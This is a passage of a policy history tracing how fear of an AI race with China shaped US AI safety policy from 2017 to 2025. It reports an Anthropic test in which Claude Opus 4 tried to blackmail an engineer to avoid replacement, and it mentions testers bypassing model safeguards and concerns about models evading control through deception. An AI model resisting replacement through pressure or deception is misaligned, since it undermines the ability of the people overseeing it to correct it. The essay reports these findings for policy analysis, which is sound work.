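The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out ways in which real teams may differ: they may hate some rivals more than others, be unsure how safe their systems are, and adjust as the race goes on. The uncertainty matters most for how teams treat evidence of danger, because in the model every team knows from the start exactly how much danger each level of safety carries. No new evidence arrives during the race, so no team can misjudge the danger, discover its mistake, or ignore evidence of it.

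Outweighing is therefore the only treatment the model explains. Its teams know exactly how great the danger is, want to avoid it, and still accept a 42% chance of disaster because each fears the other. A real developer doesn't know whether its precautions are worth 0.7 or 0.3. It might find out from a test halfway through the race, but only if the people in charge accept the result, and the model doesn't include a leader who calls the test a hoax.

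Nobody in the model can impose a minimum level of safety on all the teams, either. Readers of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, proposed adding a government regulator. That would suit a race between two American companies, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. The model also leaves out everyone except the teams. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, points out that governments in such races also risk the lives of their rivals' citizens and of people in neutral countries, who get no say.

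Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, added in Time in May 2023 that whether to race depends on how much safer a slower pace would make AI and how far one side's safety work protects the other. In the model, that work protects the other side only if the careful team wins. If developers share what they learn about controlling AI, the losing team's work also helps protect both sides, which weakens the case for racing.

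### How Washington read China's plan

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan also called for ethical norms and for ways to assess whether AI was secure, but Americans talked mostly about the 2030 goal. Transformer traces the fear of losing an AI race to 2017. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon paid for an article in The Atlantic that compared the contest with the space race. In April 2018 Defense One contrasted China's plans with the lack of any American strategy. The White House launched an American AI Initiative early in 2019, and the Pentagon issued an AI strategy.

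Companies saw that this argument was useful before most officials did. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep pace. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. One of the officials later concluded that Altman's claim about China was a sales pitch.

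In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. This was already the race argument, applied to evidence about privacy. He and the senators were not discussing AI that might escape control, but the argument works the same way whatever the danger is.

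### The 2018 warning

A few months earlier, two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), had argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both an actual race to develop AI and the story that there is one are dangerous. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. They asked researchers to find ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation instead. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics.

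The race model helps explain how a story could do this. A developer who hears that a rival nation is hostile will assign a higher value to enmity, and one who hears that the rival is close behind will think it can't take many precautions without losing its lead. Either belief can have this effect even if it is false. Two publications from 2019 repeated the warning. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of ethical guidelines, held that the race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". *Killer Apps*, an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the arms-race story gets the risks of AI wrong and adds new ones.

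One objection to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry may be real, in which case declining to mention it protects nobody. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published both views in 2019. Heather Roff warned that military language could lead to policies that make a conflict more likely. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace, agreed that the competition was not strictly an arms race, but thought that an authoritarian China determined to achieve technological supremacy might threaten free expression and self-government around the world. Demchak can be right about China without refuting Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, because talk of a race can lead people to cut corners even when the rivalry is real.

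Their case is weaker on evidence. It was a prediction, and neither they nor the writers who followed measured whether race talk had made any developer less careful. Five years later, the British institute Chatham House (2023) still wrote only that a race-like posture "could" lead states to sidestep ethical rules. It also warned that governments might come to value ethics only as a way of getting ahead.

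### The commission and the chips

Congress had meanwhile created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans. It recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of the machines that make advanced chips. The commission also took some dangers seriously, and asked the government to affirm that only human beings may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

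Several people who worked on the danger of AI also worked on the rivalry with China. Jason Matheny studied threats to human survival at the Future of Humanity Institute, which issued the race model, then worked for the commission and later in Joe Biden's White House. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, names him among a small group of officials whose work led to the chip controls. Its account is critical of them, and it discloses that its main funder also financed some of the organizations involved.

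In August 2022 Biden's officials privately told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China its A100 and H100 chips, which developers used to train the largest models. A former official says in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that Chinese military exercises around Taiwan that month made the step more urgent but did not cause it. Weeks later Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools followed in October. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a few critical technologies.

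Chip controls let the United States act on its rivalry with China without setting aside evidence of AI danger. They aim to preserve the American lead by slowing China, which does not require dropping any precaution at home. In the race model, a larger gap between the first team and the second lets the first be safer. Whether the controls had this effect is a separate question, and they may also have raised enmity, which would make the first team less safe.

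### Safety measures under Biden

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no known model had reached. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and what their own testers found when trying to make it do harm.

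The order also listed the dangers it covered: models that could help amateurs build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, and models that could evade human control through deception. Officials can most easily leave out the last of these, since it doesn't require a foreign enemy. Biden's officials included it, and used emergency powers dating from the rivalry with the Soviet Union to collect evidence on it.

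Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited China despite protests from members of his own party, and a Chinese vice minister attended. The United States and China were among 28 countries that signed a declaration on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But on the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed to work with companies on testing new models. Because Sunak issued the invitation, it is better evidence of British policy than of Biden's, although American officials signed the same declaration as China.

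In August 2024, the new U.S. AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the results embarrassed a leading American company. The U.S. institute's testers had bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts.

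American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the 2021 commission had hoped. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls the agreement the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security.

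These measures barely slowed American developers. The order called for reports but did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model, and it did not oblige the government to publish what it learned. Someone who accepted every premise of the race argument could have supported all of it. Biden's record is therefore good evidence that rivalry and concern about danger can coexist when acting on that concern barely slows developers. It is much weaker evidence of what his officials would have done if a test had given them a reason to stop an American company.

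In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety before release. Opponents financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying that it singled out the largest models and could give the public false confidence. Because he gave a different reason from the opponents' warning about China, the race argument alone can't explain the veto.

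### Aschenbrenner joins alarm to a call to win

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that AI would then improve itself quickly. He took the danger of losing control of AI seriously but concluded that the United States had to race China. He wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and that, if AI improved that quickly, a lead of a few months could be decisive.

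Zuckerberg had used China to argue against a safeguard, but Aschenbrenner used it to argue that safeguards need a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, for instance by putting more work into controlling AI while it was improving itself. In his account, once China could see that it was losing, Washington would offer to leave the Chinese government alone and share the benefits of AI, and in return China would accept limits on building it.

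The race model supports part of this. When both teams know the size of the lead, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to total safety. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.3, and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.6. But teams in the model can't widen a lead by trying harder. In the real race, China can respond to an American sprint by sprinting too, which may leave the gap unchanged and both sides with less time. Aschenbrenner's essay also has an internal tension. If a few months can decide the race, a country that is only a few months ahead has no time to give to safety. His plan needs a lead of a year or more, and a leader willing to use part of it for safety.

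Rendall and colleagues raise other doubts about the plan, which assumes that China would not attack first when it saw itself losing, that no American leader would use a monopoly on superintelligence to become a dictator at home, and that the government in the lead would want to use its lead for safety. The last assumption matters most for how officials treat evidence, because a president will give up six months of lead only if he believes the people who tell him that the system is dangerous.

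Aschenbrenner's essay reached influential people. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else. A month earlier, Amodei had proposed a gentler version in which democracies would build AI quickly together, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for reform. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers, and according to the publication Transformer it came to manage more than $1.5 billion. His financial stake is a reason to check his forecasts carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a lead over China can make AI safer.

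Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that people who warn of extinction have made matters worse. They say AI companies and safety organizations have used both the arms race and speculative catastrophes to justify putting AI into weapons and public services before anyone has shown that it is reliable. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Because he did so in the middle of the Cold War, they take his proposal as proof that a country can race and still set limits. Their picture of the period is too kind, given what the Atomic Energy Commission did with its findings on fallout. Starr's approach still has an advantage over Aschenbrenner's, because a limit fixed in advance does not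 depend on how a leader reacts to a bad result.

In 2021 Eric Schmidt's commission urged the United States to hurry on AI. But in a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang wrote that a race could push officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Weeks before the paper, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

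### "Nothing else matters"

Three days before Biden left office, two reporters wrote in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that every background conversation with his senior team came back to China. "Every move, every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us," they reported, adding that the officials "basically said" nothing else mattered.

Those are the reporters' words, summing up private talks with unnamed people. Sullivan, speaking on the record, instead told them that AI could go catastrophically wrong, that he was no "doomer", and that Trump should try to agree on a global framework for AI with Xi. The reporters also wrote that Biden's team worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. That same week, a journalist asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat to national security. He said that China or Russia would be the easy answer but chose the speed of AI, according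 to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

The blunt account still explains a good deal, including the chip controls, which Biden's officials kept extending into their last days in office. It also explains parts of the executive order, because reports on how companies protect their models from theft are useful against Chinese spies. It does not explain the tests that embarrassed Anthropic, the clause about models that deceive their makers, or the talks in Geneva.

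Sullivan also described a conversation with Marc Andreessen, the investor whose firm paid for the campaign against SB 1047. Andreessen had told him that a national security adviser should think about more than what might go wrong, and should want the world's AI to run on American technology. Sullivan called this "a very fair point". He was willing to weigh the rivalry against the dangers, and seems to have given it great weight. But no public evidence shows that Biden's officials had to choose between acting on a finding of danger and keeping all of the American lead. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before they faced that choice.

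## Paris and the renamed AI Safety Institute, January–June 2025

Nine days after Trump revoked Biden's order, the British government published the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a long study of the dangers of advanced AI. The governments at Bletchley Park had agreed to support it in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the 96 experts who wrote it. Thirty countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The American member worked at the Department of Commerce and the Chinese member at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The experts controlled the text and recommended no policies. They finished it in time for a February summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance would speak for the United States.

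### What the experts knew and disputed

Bengio and his colleagues considered several harms well established, including scams, fake sexual images of real people, biased answers and privacy breaches. They were less sure about harms more capable systems might cause.

AI systems could already carry out hacking tasks of low and medium difficulty, and with human help had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The experts could not say whether this would help attackers more than defenders. In experiments on biological weapons, an AI system sometimes planned production better than human experts who could search the internet. In response, one company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. A real attempt would still take substantial money and skill. The experts could not fully assess the danger because governments classify much of the relevant research.

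Experts disagreed most about loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable of this. Some thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Researchers had seen modest progress in abilities that a system would probably need to escape control, such as programming, hacking and getting around human oversight.

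The experts described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Cheating with AI in schools, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The report was partly out of date when it appeared. The writers had stopped considering new evidence on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than earlier ones on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that AI had become more capable since the experts finished writing, though nobody yet knew how o3 would perform outside tests.

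Opponents of early regulation can fairly cite this report, because half of the evidence dilemma is a warning against acting too soon. The experts also anticipated the race argument, warning that governments may invest less in managing risk when they believe that doing so would make them fall behind other countries. A year later, the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), still treated the evidence dilemma as the central problem.

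### Two orders and a Chinese model

Trump had revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. It was the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He justified the whole list by complaining about diversity programs, immigration and climate policy. He mentioned AI only in the title of Biden's order and did not mention China.

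Trump gave a reason connected with AI three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for this and told them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The order did not name China either. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), accused Biden of imposing rules that would "threaten American technological leadership".

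In the review, officials judged each measure only by whether it was an obstacle to dominance. An official reviewing a rule that made companies report their safety tests did not have to consider what the tests had found. But dominance was supposed to serve "human flourishing" and national security as well as the economy, so an official who wanted to keep the testing could argue that it protected national security. Much of the testing survived on those grounds.

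On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched some of the best American ones on tests of reasoning and cost far less to use. A week later, American stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value as investors reacted. Meyer (2025) reported that Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, which he said should be "laser-focused on competing to win". But he also said that a faster and cheaper way of building AI could be "a positive", according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

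David Sacks, one of the advisers in charge of the review, made the race argument explicitly on X. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model showed how competitive the race would be, and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which he said had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own. DeepSeek cannot have been the reason for the revocation, since Trump signed it a week before the market reacted to R1. R1 is also little evidence of harm from Biden's order, which had barely slowed American developers.

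R1 was better evidence that the American lead was small, though people exaggerated even that evidence. The widely quoted training cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run of an earlier DeepSeek model, not the earlier research and experiments. Others took the competition as seriously as Sacks did but drew different conclusions. According to the law firm Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025), lawmakers and companies called for tighter controls on chip exports and clearer federal standards for AI.

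The release of R1 was also evidence of danger. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent the model fifty harmful requests, and it refused none. DeepSeek had also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone could download and run it. Bengio's experts had pointed out that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. R1 therefore supports one part of the race argument, that American restraint alone cannot keep dangerous systems out of the world. It also gives Washington a reason to prepare for those systems, which requires knowing what they can do.

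### What Vance argued in Paris

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February. The transcript, in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains several arguments that later accounts have tended to treat as one.

Vance began by telling the delegates that he had come to talk about what AI could do for medicine, security, jobs and free expression, rather than about AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit. He compared AI to the steam engine and said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. The word "won" implies a contest, but the people he criticized in that passage were Europeans who were closing factories and driving reliable power off their grids.

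Vance also said that AI "is not going to replace human beings" at work. Bengio's experts had treated this as an open question. They thought AI might automate a very wide range of tasks and many people could lose their jobs, though many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the losses. Vance stated the most hopeful answer as fact, and job loss is the only danger in the experts' report that he denied outright.

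He next argued that the most aggressive calls for regulation very often come from companies that already dominate the market, so when one of them requests a safety rule, leaders should ask whether it would help the public or the company. The question is reasonable, since economists have documented many rules that protect established firms, and small firms find it harder than large ones to pay for lawyers. But big AI companies had not usually behaved as he described. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so spared most startups. Anthropic was the exception, giving the bill cautious support after its author amended it.

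Suspicion of companies is also no reason to doubt the experts' report. According to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither industry nor any government influenced its content, although companies could comment on drafts. Vance did not accuse the experts, but a listener who took his advice might dismiss every warning about AI, including theirs, as a bid for market share.

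About ten minutes into his Paris speech, Vance said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to censor speech, rewrite history and watch their citizens, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces. He promised to block such efforts and to protect American chips from theft. He also warned other countries against buying cheap, subsidized equipment from such regimes, such as surveillance cameras and 5G networks. Almost everyone in the room must have understood that he meant Chinese companies such as Huawei, but he never named China, which reports of the speech often miss.

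Vance also did not say that safety rules would let an adversary get ahead. He cited adversaries as a reason to guard American technology and refuse theirs. He came closest to the race argument near the end, when he said that choosing "to hold ourselves back" would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. That is a grave warning against restraint, but it does not mention a rival. The speech contains most of the parts of the race argument, but Vance left his listeners to connect them.

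Vance referred to Lafayette because he had held the marquis's sword on a visit the day before. He said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and he applied this idea to AI. The comparison fits hacking and biological weapons, where the danger depends on who is using the system, but it does not fit loss of control, because a sword cannot act on its own as an AI system might.

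Vance then said that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not say which concerns should stay. In roughly 2,400 words he mentioned neither Bengio's report, which the experts were presenting at the same summit, nor any test of an AI model. He may have weighed the evidence before he spoke, but the speech does not show how.

### Who signed the statement

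The summit ended with a declaration on making AI "inclusive and sustainable". About sixty countries signed it, including China, France, India, Japan and Canada, but the United States and Britain did not. Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance refused to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening rift between the United States, Europe and China, each taking a different approach to the technology.

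The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration and China signed it, though all three had signed the same warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the Paris declaration was mostly about access to AI, its energy use and its effect on work. Its signatories praised the earlier safety summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments but added little to them. The British government complained that the text did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security. Amodei, who wanted governments to act faster on safety, called the summit a missed opportunity. A government could therefore refuse to sign without rejecting any evidence of danger. China's signature is weak evidence that Beijing was worried, because it committed China to very little.

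### The case for the change of direction

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the speech and praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a product is safe before they release it. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new things unless someone shows that they cause serious harm. In its view, Biden's policy was "fundamentally fear-based". It cited Europe as an example of where such fear leads, because after decades of restrictive rules Europe has few large technology companies and depends on those of other countries.

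R Street also made the connection to China that Vance had left out. It argued that crippling American companies with regulation would allow autocratic governments "to fill the void", and that DeepSeek had shown how soon that could happen. On this view, the stakes go beyond market share because countries that adopt Chinese systems may also import Chinese limits on speech and privacy. There was some evidence for this concern at the time, since DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, likewise called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

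This is a good case against broad rules for everybody, such as the data-protection law that Vance said was burdening small firms in Europe. It is a weaker answer to the evidence of danger. R Street said Biden's policy was driven by fear, but the passages it quoted came from descriptions of biased and ineffective algorithms, and it did not discuss any finding about hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. Permissionless innovation also depends on somebody being able to show that a product is harmful. Companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, so a government that adopts the principle has more need of an office to test those models.

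### New terms for outside scientists

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was already in trouble when Vance spoke. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left earlier in February. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the American delegation to Paris would not include the institute's technical staff.

In March WIRED reported that the institute had sent new terms to its consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations that contribute research. The earlier terms had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The institute removed these and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on labeling AI-generated content and asked one group to develop testing tools that would expand America's position in AI.

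WIRED had compared two versions of an agreement with outside partners. The newer version removed skills from a list but did not forbid anyone to use them, so it was less than an order to stop safety research. Researchers told WIRED anonymously that the change would hurt ordinary users. The agreement itself is firmer evidence, partly because its language can be traced to Executive Order 14179. "Human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" come from the order's policy statement, and the concern with ideological bias appears in its opening lines. The institute's managers were following the order's instruction to agencies to bring their work into line with the goal of dominance.

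Britain had by then renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He could do this with a press release (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025) because Congress had never established the institute by law.

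In his best-known sentence, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This is an accusation of securitization, though he did not use the word, and Biden's use of the Defense Production Act gives it some basis. Lutnick also promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but the institute had never had binding standards. It tested models with their developers' consent and published guidance that companies were free to ignore. Lutnick himself still used national security to judge which dangers matter, promising in the same passage that commercial AI would remain "secure to our national security standards".

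He then gave CAISI six duties. One was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Lutnick must have used "demonstrable" to mean that testers can show a dangerous ability in an experiment. If he had meant only risks that had already caused harm, biological weapons would not belong on his list, because nobody is known to have made one with AI. Deception was also demonstrable in an experiment. Twelve days before his statement, Anthropic had published the results of a test in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, read invented emails suggesting that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail that engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic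 had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not predict what Claude would do in an office. But tests of biological knowledge do not predict an attack either, and Lutnick named biosecurity. Because he wrote "such as", CAISI could still test for deception, but he did not ask it to.

Two more duties concern foreign AI. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely other countries adopt foreign AI, and assess "the state of international AI competition". It would also look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The race argument depends on facts about the lead that few officials have measured, so an office that measures the lead could test the argument as well as support it. However, Lutnick assigned the search for covert behavior only for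 adversaries' systems, although an American model can also behave covertly without anyone having planted a backdoor in it. The statement's introduction does mention "vulnerabilities and threats" in American systems, which gives CAISI's testers some room to look for covert behavior there too.

Abroad, CAISI would "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of technical standards. This makes the testing office an advocate for the industry it tests. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear energy and judged its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely for that reason. CAISI has less power to abuse, since it does not license anything. But an office that must also argue that foreign rules are unnecessary has a reason to delay publishing results that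 would justify them.

The remaining duties were to help industry write voluntary security standards and to develop tests with the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments.

### Old duties and new ones

Biden gave the institute his clearest instructions in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, which made it the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and listed the abilities it should test for. The other old duties in the table come from the institute's own statements and its work during 2024.

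| Duty | AI Safety Institute, late 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with developers | Main government contact for voluntary tests before and after release | Main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behavior by AI acting on its own, AI that builds other dangerous AI | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
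| Guidance | Voluntary guidance on safety and misuse | Voluntary guidance and standards on security |
| Work with other agencies | Task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and others | The same departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office |
| Individual rights | Part of its mission | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI systems | No stated duty | Test adversaries' systems and assess the competition |
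| Work abroad | Organized a network of similar institutes from eight other countries and the European Union | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules and seek dominance in standards |

CAISI kept most of the institute's work for developers. Its role as their main contact was described in almost the same words, and it still tested for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick dropped the institute's concern with individual rights, along with its mentions of malicious behavior by AI acting on its own and of AI that builds other dangerous AI. Those two dangers are the closest to loss of control, so they bear most directly on how much winning the race would be worth.

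Lutnick narrowed the question. He accepted that AI could be dangerous and told CAISI to collect evidence, but he asked mainly about dangers from human enemies. The best defense of this choice is that CAISI had limited resources. It was a small office, testers knew better how to measure hacking than deception, and Bengio's experts had agreed that existing systems could not yet escape control, so CAISI might reasonably have started with hacking. But the experts also disagreed widely about the next several years, and tests of unsupervised behavior were among the few ways to find out who was right. If CAISI stopped looking for this danger, it wouldn't know when the evidence changed, and adding one line to the list of tests would have taken little work.

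Other ways of setting aside evidence appeared less clearly during these months. Vance's remarks about incumbents encouraged people to discredit warnings, and he denied the danger to jobs. There is no good example of outweighing, because no senior official publicly accepted a finding from Bengio's report and argued that competition with China mattered more. Withholding had not begun by June 2025, but Lutnick gave CAISI no duty to publish its results, which made it easier for the office to stop publishing them in 2026.

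Rivalry with China explains only part of the change in US policy. Sacks and R Street explicitly cited competition with China, and Lutnick gave CAISI several duties that concern adversaries. But Trump's first order and the consortium's new terms stem more from domestic disputes over diversity, bias and online speech, and a president might have acted much the same on those issues without a foreign competitor in AI. Deregulation is also a longstanding Republican cause.

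Some people thought that little had changed except the name. Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School acknowledged that the renaming might look like bureaucratic housekeeping, but argued that it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. Events over the following months gave considerable support to the view that little had changed. CAISI stayed inside the same standards agency and kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. The new name may even have protected the office, because an administration that distrusted the word "safety" had less reason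 to close a center for standards and innovation.

Those flaws fell under cybersecurity, which was on both lists. Their discovery shows that CAISI's staff remained capable and that companies still gave them access. The view that little had changed is therefore mostly right about the testing that Lutnick kept, but it is less convincing about the study of how models behave. CAISI's staff were still free to examine whether an American model would deceive its users or resist its makers, but after June 2025 that was no longer part of their stated job.

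## Congress, the AI Action Plan and the Pentagon, May 2025–March 2026

Lutnick could rename the testing office with a press release, but supporters of the race argument needed Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. On 8 May 2025, a few weeks before Lutnick's statement, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said when he announced the hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). His witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam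 Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reported that all four asked for policies that would make AI projects easier to build and finance.

Cruz asked each of the four witnesses what would happen if the federal government or the states adopted a "heavy-handed" European approach. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he recalled that they all agreed it would be disastrous. He asked only about the heaviest kind of regulation, so a witness could reject it and still think that developers should have to publish their safety tests.

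Altman had once asked for heavy regulation. In May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed independent audits, tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and a new agency to license the most capable models. In 2025 he told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for the American lead. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) noted how far opinion in Congress had moved in the same direction.

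The evidence of danger had not weakened in those two years. In February 2025 OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI's competitive position had changed much more. In 2023 it was well ahead, and licensing would have been hardest on the companies trying to catch up. By 2025 it had several close rivals, and waiting for approval would have delayed its own releases. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2025), quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House that March of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

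Altman may sincerely have concluded that a licensing agency would work badly. But each position suited his company when he took it, so neither testimony is much evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

The hearing also covered only part of the evidence of AI danger. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists deepfakes, privacy, copyright and jobs among the subjects that senators and witnesses discussed, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

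### The ten-year bar on state laws

Two weeks later, on 22 May, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill, with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. Later that day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 along with the results of the blackmail test. It also put the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons.

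The practical argument for the clause was that state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year. A company cannot easily train one model for Colorado and another for Texas, so the strictest state might set the rules for the whole country, while Chinese developers would answer to a single government. This is a good argument for one national law, but the House had not written one, and the clause would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

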